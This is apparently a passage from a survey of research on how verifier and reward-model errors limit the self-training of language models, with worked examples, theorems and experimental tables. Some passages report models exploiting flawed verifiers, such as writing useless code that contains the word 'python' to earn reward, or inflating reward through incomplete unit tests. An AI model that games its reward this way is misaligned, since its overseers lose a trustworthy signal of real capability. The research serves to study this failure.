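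Mistakes by human annotators had a similar effect. BIRD is a collection of questions paired with database queries that should answer them. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples by hand and corrected errors in 372. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original version than on the corrected one. Forward correction did not consistently help either.

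### Why some studies find that noise is harmless

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after the experimenters reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Reversed rewards give every wrong answer to a question the same reward, whereas a wrong answer key rewards one particular answer, which may make that answer easier to learn. Qwen also started at only 4.8%, so much of its improvement probably came from learning the required answer format. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed for just 30% of questions.

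Qwen models can also improve on some benchmarks without useful feedback. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the theory predicts no improvement. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

The Qwen model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the gain from random rewards also disappeared on AIME 2025, which was published after the model's release. Researchers have proposed other explanations besides memorization and have not settled on one. Still, 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model, so their results may understate how much verifier errors would harm other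 models.

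## Where does training end when the verifier makes the same mistakes every time?

Training tends to end with the model sharing the verifier's mistakes. Random errors push a model in different directions and mostly cancel out, but a repeated mistake pushes it the same way every round. Yi, Liu and colleagues prove in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) that a simple statistical model converges to the verifier's estimate of the truth, even if that estimate is wrong. By this account, an outside verifier raises the limit only if its estimate is better than the one the model would otherwise reach.

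### A verifier with a centre and a tolerance

Yi and colleagues study linear regression, which predicts an outcome y from known inputs x:

y = x·θ* + noise

Here θ* stands for the true coefficients. For taxi fares, θ* might be the price per kilometre, and the noise would cover traffic and waiting time. The generator is an estimate of θ*. Multiplying chosen inputs by this estimate and adding noise produces synthetic data.

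The verifier has a centre, θ_c, which is its own estimate of the coefficients, and a tolerance, r. It accepts a data point if the outcome is close enough to what θ_c predicts:

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here ‖x‖ is the size of the input, and σ_c is an allowance for ordinary noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*. The generator receives only the verdicts, not θ_c or r.

The first estimate comes from a small set of real data. In each later round, the generator produces synthetic data, the verifier filters it, and the next estimate is fitted only to the points that pass. The real data therefore influences later rounds only through the first estimate.

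### One round reduces variance but can add bias

A simple example is training that estimates one unknown number. Suppose its true value is 1.0 and real measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 100 measurements has a typical error of 0.1. In a single round, the generator produces a very large number of values around this average, the verifier keeps those within 1 of its own centre, and the average of the kept values becomes the new estimate.

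If the verifier's centre is also 1.0, filtering improves the estimate by moving it toward 1.0. When the first average is too high, more synthetic values fall above the accepted range than below it, so removing the values outside the range lowers the average. The reverse happens when the first average is too low. A verifier with a centre of 1.2 instead moves every estimate toward 1.2.

Yi and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula. With n₀ real measurements and n₁ accepted synthetic ones, the expected squared error after one round, in units of the noise variance, is approximately:

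m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀

If the generator were exactly right, the noise that passed the filter would have mean m₁, variance m₂ and third central moment m₃, a measure of asymmetry. Before filtering, the error from the small real sample is 1/n₀. Filtering reduces this error because m₂ is always below 1. More synthetic data shrinks the first term, but no amount of data reduces m₁², which comes from the verifier's bias.

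The table applies the formula to the example, with unlimited synthetic data. The errors are square roots of the expected squared error.

| Real measurements | Error before filtering | After one round, centre at 1.0 | After one round, centre at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The verifier centred at 1.2 improves the estimate from 25 measurements but worsens the one from 100. Whether a biased verifier helps therefore depends on how good the model already is.

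### Many rounds end at the verifier's centre

For repeated rounds, Yi and colleagues prove that there is a number ρ below 1 such that the estimate after k rounds, θ_k, satisfies:

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + pσ² Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1)/n_j

E is the average over many repetitions, p is the number of coefficients, σ² is the noise variance, and n_j is the number of accepted points per coefficient in each round. The sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1. The first term shrinks with every round because filtering multiplies the distance from θ_c by at most ρ. The second term comes from using finite samples and disappears if the samples grow without limit. The estimate then converges to θ_c from any starting point.

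Without noise, the process is simple to follow. Suppose the truth is 1.0, θ_c is 1.2, and each round leaves 80% of the distance to θ_c:

next estimate = 1.2 + 0.8 × (current estimate − 1.2)

The table follows two models, one starting at 2.0 and the other at 0.95.

| Rounds | Estimate from 2.0 | Error | Estimate from 0.95 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
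| 2 | 1.71 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 0.46 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 1.20 | 0.20 |

The model that starts at 2.0 improves in every round and ends with an error of 0.2. The model that starts at 0.95 is exactly right after one round, but then overshoots and ends four times as far from the truth as it started. The verifier's acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer could not tell from the verdicts when to stop training.

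If self-verified training would have left a model at 1.5, switching to this outside verifier would cut its final error from 0.5 to 0.2. If self-verified training would have left the model at 1.1, switching would double its final error from 0.1 to 0.2.

Making a biased verifier stricter brings the model to the same wrong answer in fewer rounds. In the example with one unknown number, the verifier's centre is 1.2. If the verifier accepts values within about 2.1 of that centre, each round leaves 80% of the model's distance from it. If it accepts only values within 1, each round leaves about 29%. At these rates, a model that starts at 2.0 gets within 0.01 of 1.2 after 20 rounds with the lenient verifier and after 4 with the strict one.

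This result requires the verifier to reject both values that are too high and values that are too low. If it accepts everything below some cut-off, the estimate has no centre to settle at, and Yi and colleagues prove that it reaches ever lower values without limit. A judge that rejects essays for being too short but never for being too long might similarly lead a language model to write longer and longer essays.

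### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues also tested their predictions on a small image generator. They trained it on 500 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. The verifier was a second network that estimated whether an image was real. For each digit, it kept the 10% of generated images that scored highest. They trained the strongest verifier on 60,000 real images.

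Image quality was measured by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. With the strongest verifier, FID improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 after 40 rounds. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Retraining without a verifier made the images much worse. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, image quality levelled off earlier or declined.

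The generator's images improved because the verifier's verdicts carried information from tens of thousands of images that the generator had never trained on. When Yi and colleagues trained the first generator on all 60,000 images, the same kind of filtering still prevented a collapse but no longer improved FID. This fits the theory well, since the verifier no longer had extra information.

Another measure, the negative evidence lower bound, reflects how poorly the model accounts for real images it has not seen, so lower is better. It improved for roughly 10 to 15 rounds, then got worse and ended near 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 more synthetic images in each round changed how fast the measure improved at first, but all three runs ended at about the same level. FID kept improving in the later rounds, probably because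 the verifier selected images that looked realistic, whether or not they covered the full variety of handwriting.

However, the verifier's bias may not fully explain the plateau. Yi and colleagues note that 500 images also limit the variety of digits the generator can produce. The experiment's filter also always kept the best tenth of the images, whereas the theorem's filter applies a fixed tolerance.

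The news experiment is harder to explain with the theory. Yi and colleagues first trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, on 12.5% of the articles and summaries in the XSUM collection. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarized the training articles and then trained on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the reference summaries. Its score on new articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, the score fluctuated around its starting value.

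The verifier in this experiment scored summaries by their word overlap with the references, and the final test used the same score, so the verifier had no obvious bias to stop progress. A more likely cause of the plateau is that the model wrote only its most probable summary of each article, which left little variety to select from. The plateau could therefore come from limited coverage, and a plateau alone does not show that a verifier is biased.

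### A larger model as the verifier

Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5-7B on GSM8K for several rounds, with the larger Qwen-1.5-72B as a fixed outside verifier of its solutions. Pass@k still fell for large k, as it had when the 7B model judged its own solutions. It did not fall when the correct answers served as the verifier.

Song and colleagues explain that on some questions, the 7B model concentrated on wrong answers that the 72B model accepted. The test shows that a much larger verifier does not necessarily prevent the loss of variety, but it covers only one generator and one set of problems. Pass@k at large k also does not show where single-attempt accuracy would settle.

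A single question shows how this can happen. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions are correct, 20% give one particular wrong answer, and 40% give other wrong answers. The verifier always accepts the particular wrong answer and always rejects the others. It also rejects one in ten correct solutions at random. If training copies the accepted solutions perfectly, accuracy changes as follows:

| Rounds | Correct | Wrong, but the verifier accepts them |
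|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 5 | 54% | 46% |
| 10 | 41% | 59% |
| 20 | 20% | 80% |

The first round removes the wrong solutions that the verifier can catch. The verifier always accepts the wrong solutions that remain, but still rejects a tenth of correct ones. Its J (TPR − FPR) therefore falls from 0.57 (0.9 − 0.33) to −0.1 (0.9 − 1) after one round. A positive J at the start of training guarantees progress only if the verifier's error rates stay the same, and they change when its mistakes are systematic.

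If the verifier accepted every correct solution, accuracy would rise to 67% and stay there. Small differences in how often it accepts the remaining answers determine whether accuracy levels off or starts to fall.

Zhu and Kang report a similar loss of variety in their experiments with wrong answer keys. After training on keys drawn from its own mistakes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored up to 6.1% below the untrained model when it had more than one attempt. It also wrote shorter solutions than the model trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang call this strengthening of existing mistakes a confirmation bias loop.

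### A theorem with a more optimistic conclusion

In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) prove that repeated training can reach almost perfect accuracy even if most of the answers supplied from outside are wrong. Their method needs a set of prompts, a checker that makes no errors, and an outside source of answers, such as human writers. The source must correctly answer at least a share β of any prompts it receives.

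Each round has three steps:

1. The model answers every prompt k times, and the checker keeps a correct answer wherever there is one.
2. The prompts without a correct answer go to the outside source. Its answers join the training data unchecked, with a fixed total weight α.
3. The model trains on all the data collected so far.

If ε is the error rate the developer will tolerate, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least 1 − ε, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, after T rounds if:

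T ≥ log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

k ≥ (2 log T + log |P|)/β

Here |P| is the number of prompts. Suppose the outside source gets one answer in ten right, the target is 95% accuracy, and α is 0.05. Training then needs 58 rounds. With 7,000 prompts, the model must answer each prompt about 170 times per round.

The method works because in every round the outside source solves some of the prompts it had not yet solved, at least a tenth of them when β is 0.1. Once a correct answer enters the training data, the model produces it often enough for the checker to find it among later samples. The checker then adds more copies, which gradually outweigh the wrong answers.

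The two theorems make quite different assumptions:

| | Yi and colleagues | Amin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The same bias in every round | No errors |
| Answers from outside | None after the first estimate | At least a share β correct in every round |
| Training data | The latest round only | Every round so far |
| What the model can learn | The coefficients of a linear model | Any set of answers, exactly |
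| End point | The verifier's centre | Almost every training prompt correct |

The error-free checker accounts for most of the difference. Yi and colleagues' theorem also predicts convergence to the truth when the verifier is unbiased. If the checker in Amin and colleagues' method accepted a wrong answer, the prompt would count as solved and would not go to the outside source, and the wrong answer would enter the training data again in every round. Keeping all the data would preserve these errors along with the correct answers.

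Coverage doesn't limit the result because the outside source keeps supplying answers that the model may never have found. The assumption that β stays constant is a strong one, however, because the easiest prompts drop out first. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that human writers who answer the easy programming questions correctly may get far fewer of the remaining ones right. They argue that an improving model could help by giving people better drafts to correct.

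Amin and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, using 7,000 training problems from GSM8K. The outside source was the original model, which made 56,000 attempts per round, spread over the problems it received. It returned the correct attempts at each problem, or a wrong answer if none were correct. The table shows the results after five rounds.

| Training | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 8 attempts | New problems |
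|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 62.6% | 21.9% |
| All of the model's own answers | 13.9% | 39.3% | 15.3% |
| Its own correct answers only | 49.7% | 72.8% | 37.1% |
| Plus outside answers to random problems | 54.2% | 78.3% | 42.0% |
| Plus outside answers to unsolved problems | 57.4% | 84.3% | 44.6% |

Outside answers raised accuracy on new problems by up to 7.5 points. Accuracy still reached 43.8% in another version where half of these answers were wrong. On a set of short programming tasks with only 374 training problems, outside answers made almost no difference on new tasks (32.8% against 32.0%).

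Since the outside source was an earlier copy of the same model, the extra accuracy came from searching longer for answers to hard problems and using the answer key to recognize correct ones. The results support giving more attention to problems the model cannot yet solve. The experiments did not test an unreliable checker, and accuracy on the training problems was still far from perfect after five rounds.

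### How far the linear model carries over to language models

Yi and colleagues caution that language may have no single true model comparable to θ*, and they regard their experiments beyond regression as qualitative support. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a related result that does not depend on a linear model. When a curator selects the outputs for the next round of training, the average score under the curator's preferences rises and the variation in scores disappears. Training therefore converges on the curator's preferences, whether or not they match the developer's goals.

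Experiments with language models contradict the linear model on the effect of tolerance. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* used a verifier that accepted sums within 10% of the correct value. This range is centred on the correct answer, so the linear model would predict convergence to the truth. Instead, Qwen3-1.7B ended at 69.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% after training with a perfect verifier. OLMo3-7B ended at 54.3%, compared with 93.5%.

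The difference probably arises because the amount of noise in linear regression is fixed, whereas a language model can learn to produce only values inside the accepted range. With fixed noise, the generator keeps producing values outside the range, and filtering them out pulls its average toward the centre. By about step 50, the verifier accepted almost every answer from the language models, so its verdicts no longer did much to favour exact answers over near misses.

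The linear model does better at predicting the effect of a one-sided error. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value, the range of accepted answers was half as wide, but the models did worse, especially OLMo. Cutting off one side moves the centre of the range away from the correct value, and in the linear model that shift does lasting damage however narrow the range is.

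The starting point can also matter more than it does in the linear model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could already produce nearly correct sums, and tolerating near misses caused its accuracy to collapse at every setting except the smallest, 0.01%.

Consistently rejecting correct answers did much less harm, as long as the model could find another way to write them. One verifier in the same study rejected every correct answer that contained a common mathematical formatting mark. Qwen3-1.7B learned to avoid the mark and ended at 85.2%, almost the same as with a perfect verifier. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and still learned to do the sums. But if a verifier rejected every answer to a category of questions, the model would have no accepted answers in that category to learn from.

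Even repeated false positives may do little harm if a model cannot find a general way to trigger them. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete unit tests inflated the reward during training by about 8 points, but accuracy on new programming tasks hardly changed. Gupta and Joshi think the largest gap in research on verifier errors is the lack of a theory for errors that a model can learn to trigger. Yi and colleagues' theorem does not fill this gap because it concerns a linear model, which cannot learn to trigger errors in this way.

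A limited supply of correct information can move the end point closer to the true value. In the noise-free example, suppose each new estimate gives 10% weight to real data that averages exactly 1.0 and 90% to the filtered synthetic data. The model then settles at about 1.13 instead of 1.20, which cuts its final error by more than a third. If the real data gets 50% of the weight, the model settles at about 1.03.

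*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested a similar remedy by replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. One correct check every ten steps was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. But a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python" led the models to write useless code in place of arithmetic, and preventing that collapse took a correct check every second step.

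## How much can a trained reward model or a different model add?

When no answer key or proof checker exists, developers usually turn to a reward model or a second language model for outside verification. Such a verifier also makes mistakes, but it can still raise the limit if it rejects wrong answers that the generator would accept. Most of the evidence comes from using these verifiers to choose the best of several answers, without training the generator on the choices. Two experiments compared an outside model with self-verification during training, and the outside model changed the final score by −0.8 to +3.4 points.

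### What one selection step gains

Suppose a generator writes N answers to a problem, and a verifier picks the one with the highest score. Let G be an answer's true quality and P its score, both normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their averages. If the correlation between them is ρ, then:

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

Here Z is the part of an answer's quality that the score misses. Z is independent of the score, so it still averages zero when we pick the answer with the highest score. The expected quality of that answer is therefore ρ times the expected highest score. A perfect verifier has a ρ of 1, so selecting with an imperfect verifier gives ρ times the gain of selecting with a perfect one. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) prove this in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* and call ρ an exchange rate between computing and capability.

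The highest of 16 normally distributed scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Using a perfect verifier to pick the best of 16 answers therefore raises quality by 1.77 standard deviations on average. If the verifier's scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.8 with quality, the gain is 0.8 × 1.77 = 1.41 standard deviations.

| Answers to choose from | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
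| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.87 | 1.17 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.26 | 1.41 |

Extra answers can make up for a weaker verifier, but the number needed rises quickly as ρ falls. A verifier with a ρ of 0.5 needs 256 answers to gain what one with a ρ of 0.8 gains from 16. Matching a perfect verifier's choice from N answers takes N^(1/ρ²) answers when N is very large. Reddy and Karmakar warn that this formula overestimates the number needed at ordinary values of N. For a verifier with a ρ of 0.8 to match a perfect verifier's choice from 16 answers, the formula gives 76 answers, but the true number is about 45.

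The verifier becomes less informative after a round of training. If the generator learned to copy the answers the verifier chose from groups of 16, the scores of its new answers would vary much less than before, but the part of their quality that the verifier misses would vary just as much. The correlation between score and quality would fall from 0.8 to about 0.59.

Real verifiers don't follow the formula closely. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's programming tests, a verifier with a ρ of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of a perfect verifier's result when choosing from 4,096 programs. Language models judging real code had a ρ of only 0.12 but achieved 74% when choosing from 32. The 74% overstates how much selection helped, because it includes the quality the programs would have had without it. But selection also depends only on which answer scores highest, whereas ρ reflects how well the scores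 track quality across all the answers. A version of the formula based on rankings predicted the judges' results with a typical error of about 4%.

### Learning to verify without learning to solve

A reward model often starts as a copy of an ordinary language model, and its outside information comes from the labels used to train it. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that such training can make a model a good judge of problems it cannot solve. The task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of valid and invalid routes. On new networks, it ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, but it never produced a valid route itself.

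This model was an implicit reward model, which scores an answer by how much training has changed its probability:

score = β ln(new probability / original probability)

Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can score every correct answer higher than every wrong one by a margin δ even if its chance of producing a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that was right once in a million attempts could learn to rank every correct answer above every wrong one while still being right at most 2.7 times in a million.

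Even a judge this good could help train a generator only if the generator sometimes finds a valid route.

The design of the reward model also matters. An explicit reward model adds a small output layer that turns the language model's internal representation of an answer into a score, while an implicit one computes the score from the probabilities the language model assigns to the answer's words. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds on the same preferences, starting from the same six language models. The implicit models were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated answers because they relied more on the exact wording, but they did as well as the explicit models or better on mathematics and code. Sensitivity to wording could be a weakness in repeated training, since a generator's wording changes from round to round, but these tests measured only how well the models ranked answers.

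### Larger and smaller verifiers

Song and colleagues paired generators and verifiers of different sizes from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. For a given generator, the generation-verification gap grew with the compute used to train the verifier. For a given verifier, the gap shrank as the generator became more capable. Small models did not reliably improve larger models' answers and sometimes produced no gain.

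*Variation in Verification* (2025), which tested every combination of 15 generators and 15 verifiers, helps explain why. As generators improved, verifiers accepted nearly all the correct answers but caught a smaller share of the mistakes. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which gives a verifier an obvious reason to reject the answer. A strong generator may overlook a case and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks sound.

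If training a generator has the same effect as making it larger, a fixed verifier will catch a smaller share of its mistakes with each round. Progress could then stop even though the verifier is still as accurate on the original generator's answers. Song and colleagues did not train the generators in this grid against the other models' verdicts, so the grid does not show how soon this would happen.

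### Do models from different families make different mistakes?

A verifier doesn't have to be larger than the generator if it makes different mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. They measured gain by how much more often accepted answers were correct than answers overall, which is much like the generation-verification gap.

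On average, models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checks by another model in the same family, and most from checks by a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from models in other families.

Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own work. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check it while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. A second check by the same model would then repeat the first.

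Lu and colleagues also compared the text of different models' solutions. A verifier accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the generator's. Across verifier-generator pairs from different model families, greater similarity was associated with smaller gains.

However, the averages for the three kinds of checking cover different generators. A strong model that checks other families' answers mostly checks weaker models, which have more room to improve and make more obvious mistakes. Some of the apparent benefit of using a checker from a different family may therefore come from checking weaker generators. Lu and colleagues also used the verdicts only to select answers, not to train a generator.

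*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of models by how much their mistakes overlap. It builds on a measure that adjusts for chance agreement. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The paper's version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

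Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' answers to about 8,700 questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. After adjusting for accuracy, the researchers still found correlations of between 0.35 and 0.65 between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received.

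Choosing a verifier from a different model family may help less as models improve. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, and also that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or a base architecture.

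Changing the type of verifier does not guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with specialized decision models. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when prompted to avoid its suspected weaknesses. The cause is unclear. The judges may share training data or read the marking scheme too literally, and some of the apparent errors they share may reflect disagreement among the human raters who set the standard.

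### Combining several weak verifiers

Using several verifiers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. Ten such judges provide about as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number would provide less information than five independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system seemed significantly better only when these shared errors were ignored.

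Verifiers also differ greatly in accuracy, so in a simple average the poor ones can outweigh the good ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that gives more weight to the verifiers it estimates to be more accurate. It estimates accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree, using correct answers for only about 1% of the questions.

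Agreement between verifiers can reveal their accuracy. Suppose three verifiers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on correct and incorrect answers alike. If their errors are independent, the first two agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. If all three are better than chance, only one set of accuracies fits these rates, so a developer can calculate the accuracies from them.

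Shared errors can badly distort this calculation. If the two weaker verifiers make some of the same mistakes and therefore agree on 80% of answers, the estimates become 75%, 97% and 82%, which makes the best verifier look like the worst. Weaver fits all pairs of verifiers at once and discards verifiers that seem unreliable, but it still assumes independent errors.

In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Weaver combined 33 reward models and language-model judges, none larger than 72 billion parameters. The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer.

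| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer, no selection | 68.4% |
| Self-verification | 66.9% |
| Ten reward models with equal weights | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| One highly ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver closed most of the accuracy gap between taking Llama's first answer and always choosing the best one, while self-verification did slightly worse than taking the first answer. If Llama learned to always give the answers Weaver chose, its accuracy on these questions would rise by 19 points. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not train Llama on those answers, so the result shows how well the verifiers can select answers but not where repeated training would level off. They also trained a much smaller verifier of about 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a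 tiny fraction of the compute, which would make it practical to score the many answers needed for training.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gains shrank as they added more verifiers, which they attribute to the verifiers making the same mistakes on hard questions. They also tried sorting questions by the ratio of correct to incorrect answers and fitting each group separately. Calculating that ratio requires an answer key, so any result that uses this sorting depends partly on one.

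### Training on another model's answers

Goel and colleagues also tested whether differences between models help during training. They trained students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 3 billion. The supervisors had first learned each task from correct labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training and the supervisors averaged 79.2%. After training, the students averaged 82.5%, higher than their supervisors. Students trained on the correct labels averaged 86.3%.

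Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 when adjusted for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Most of the apparent effect of similarity therefore reflected how much more accurate the supervisor was.

The students correctly answered 72% of the questions where their supervisor was wrong but a student trained on correct labels would have been right. This was after a single round of training, so it does not contradict the theory that a generator eventually learns its verifier's repeated mistakes.

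Sun and colleagues' solver-verifier equations predict a higher limit with a better verifier. They ran ten passes of training with help from DeepSeek-V3. In ordinary self-training, the small model learned from the best of its own answers, as chosen by its own check. For a limited number of problems, they replaced that choice with an answer from DeepSeek-V3. They introduced these answers all at the start, evenly throughout training, or all in the eighth pass. The table averages the results of the three schedules.

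| Model and problems | Before training | Self-training | With DeepSeek-V3's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% | +1.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% | +3.35 |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% | +0.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% | −0.77 |

DeepSeek-V3 helped only where it was much better than the small models. It solved 60% of the MATH problems, compared with the 45% and 49% that the small models reached alone. On GSM8K, it solved 91%, only two or three points more than the self-trained models.

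This is weak evidence that an outside verifier raises the limit, because DeepSeek-V3 supplied answers and never judged the small models' own work. Answers carry more information than verdicts. The scores are also for the training problems, so the small models may have partly memorized DeepSeek-V3's answers, and their gains on new problems could be larger or smaller.

Sun and colleagues' theory predicts that the timing of the outside answers will make little difference to the final result. This held in three of the four cases, where the schedules ended within about a point of one another. For Llama on MATH, however, introducing the answers at the start led to 53.5%, versus 51.3% when they were introduced in the eighth pass. Each problem kept its outside answer for the rest of training, so early answers had more time to take effect.

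### Teaching a verifier with reference solutions

A model that cannot find the mistake in a solution may be able to find it when also shown a correct solution. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan use this difference to train a verifier without human criticism or a stronger model.

One method uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives a problem, an attempted solution and a reference solution, while the student receives only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict and an explanation of what is wrong, and training moves its probabilities for each word toward the teacher's. A separate reward encourages correct verdicts. After training, the student judges attempts without reference solutions.

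Wu and Raghunathan first tested the verifier with a generator that they did not train further. Qwen3-8B attempted hard mathematics problems and revised its solutions for up to 20 rounds in response to criticism. On problems that it originally solved in some, but fewer than 20%, of its attempts, its final accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained copy of itself as the verifier, 27.4% with the trained verifier, and 26.4% with a trained verifier of only 4 billion parameters. Training therefore made up for the smaller verifier's size, which qualifies the pattern in Song and colleagues' grid.

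The verifier's explanations mattered as well as its verdicts. Wu and Raghunathan tested this with perfect verdicts. Compared with telling the generator only that its solution seemed incorrect, adding an untrained verifier's explanation raised final accuracy by 5.2 points, and the trained verifier's explanation added another 3.2. Training a verifier only to give correct verdicts helped little. They also tried having GPT-5.2 grade the verifier's criticism, an approach similar to DeepSeekMath-V2's, but it had little effect.

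They then froze the verifier and used it to train the generator, starting from a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under RLVR. In each attempt, the generator wrote a solution, received criticism from the verifier and revised the solution. The reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known answer.

The generator's first attempts improved, even though the reward applied only to the final version. On new problems, without a verifier, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on those that the original Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 attempts, and from 36.7% to 47.7% on those it had occasionally solved. Training with ordinary RLVR for the same number of extra steps brought no gain, so extra training time cannot explain the improvement.

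Most of this improvement did not depend on the trained verifier. Across both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy was 29.8% with the generator's own criticism and 31.2% with the trained verifier's. The test set had only about 300 problems, so this 1.4-point difference could easily be due to chance. The trained verifier had a clearer advantage when the generator could also revise its work at test time, with accuracy after 20 rounds of 43.3%, compared with 39.4% for self-verification.

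In every run, the reward still came from known answers, so a wrong final answer received no reward even when the generator's own criticism had suggested it. The experiment therefore shows that criticism and revision can make better use of an answer key, but not that either verifier could replace one.

Revision may help by producing more correct answers for the reward to reinforce. If each attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of success, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer and so give GRPO no training signal. If revision raised the chance to 20%, only about one group in six would have no correct answer. This would explain how training could start producing gains again after ordinary RLVR had levelled off, even when the generator criticises its own answers.

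Wu and Raghunathan ran only one cycle of this training, with a fixed verifier. They propose retraining the verifier on the improved generator's mistakes and then repeating the process, which might keep the verifier from falling behind the generator. Each retraining would still require problems that already have reference solutions.

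## What happens when a model is trained hard against an imperfect reward model?

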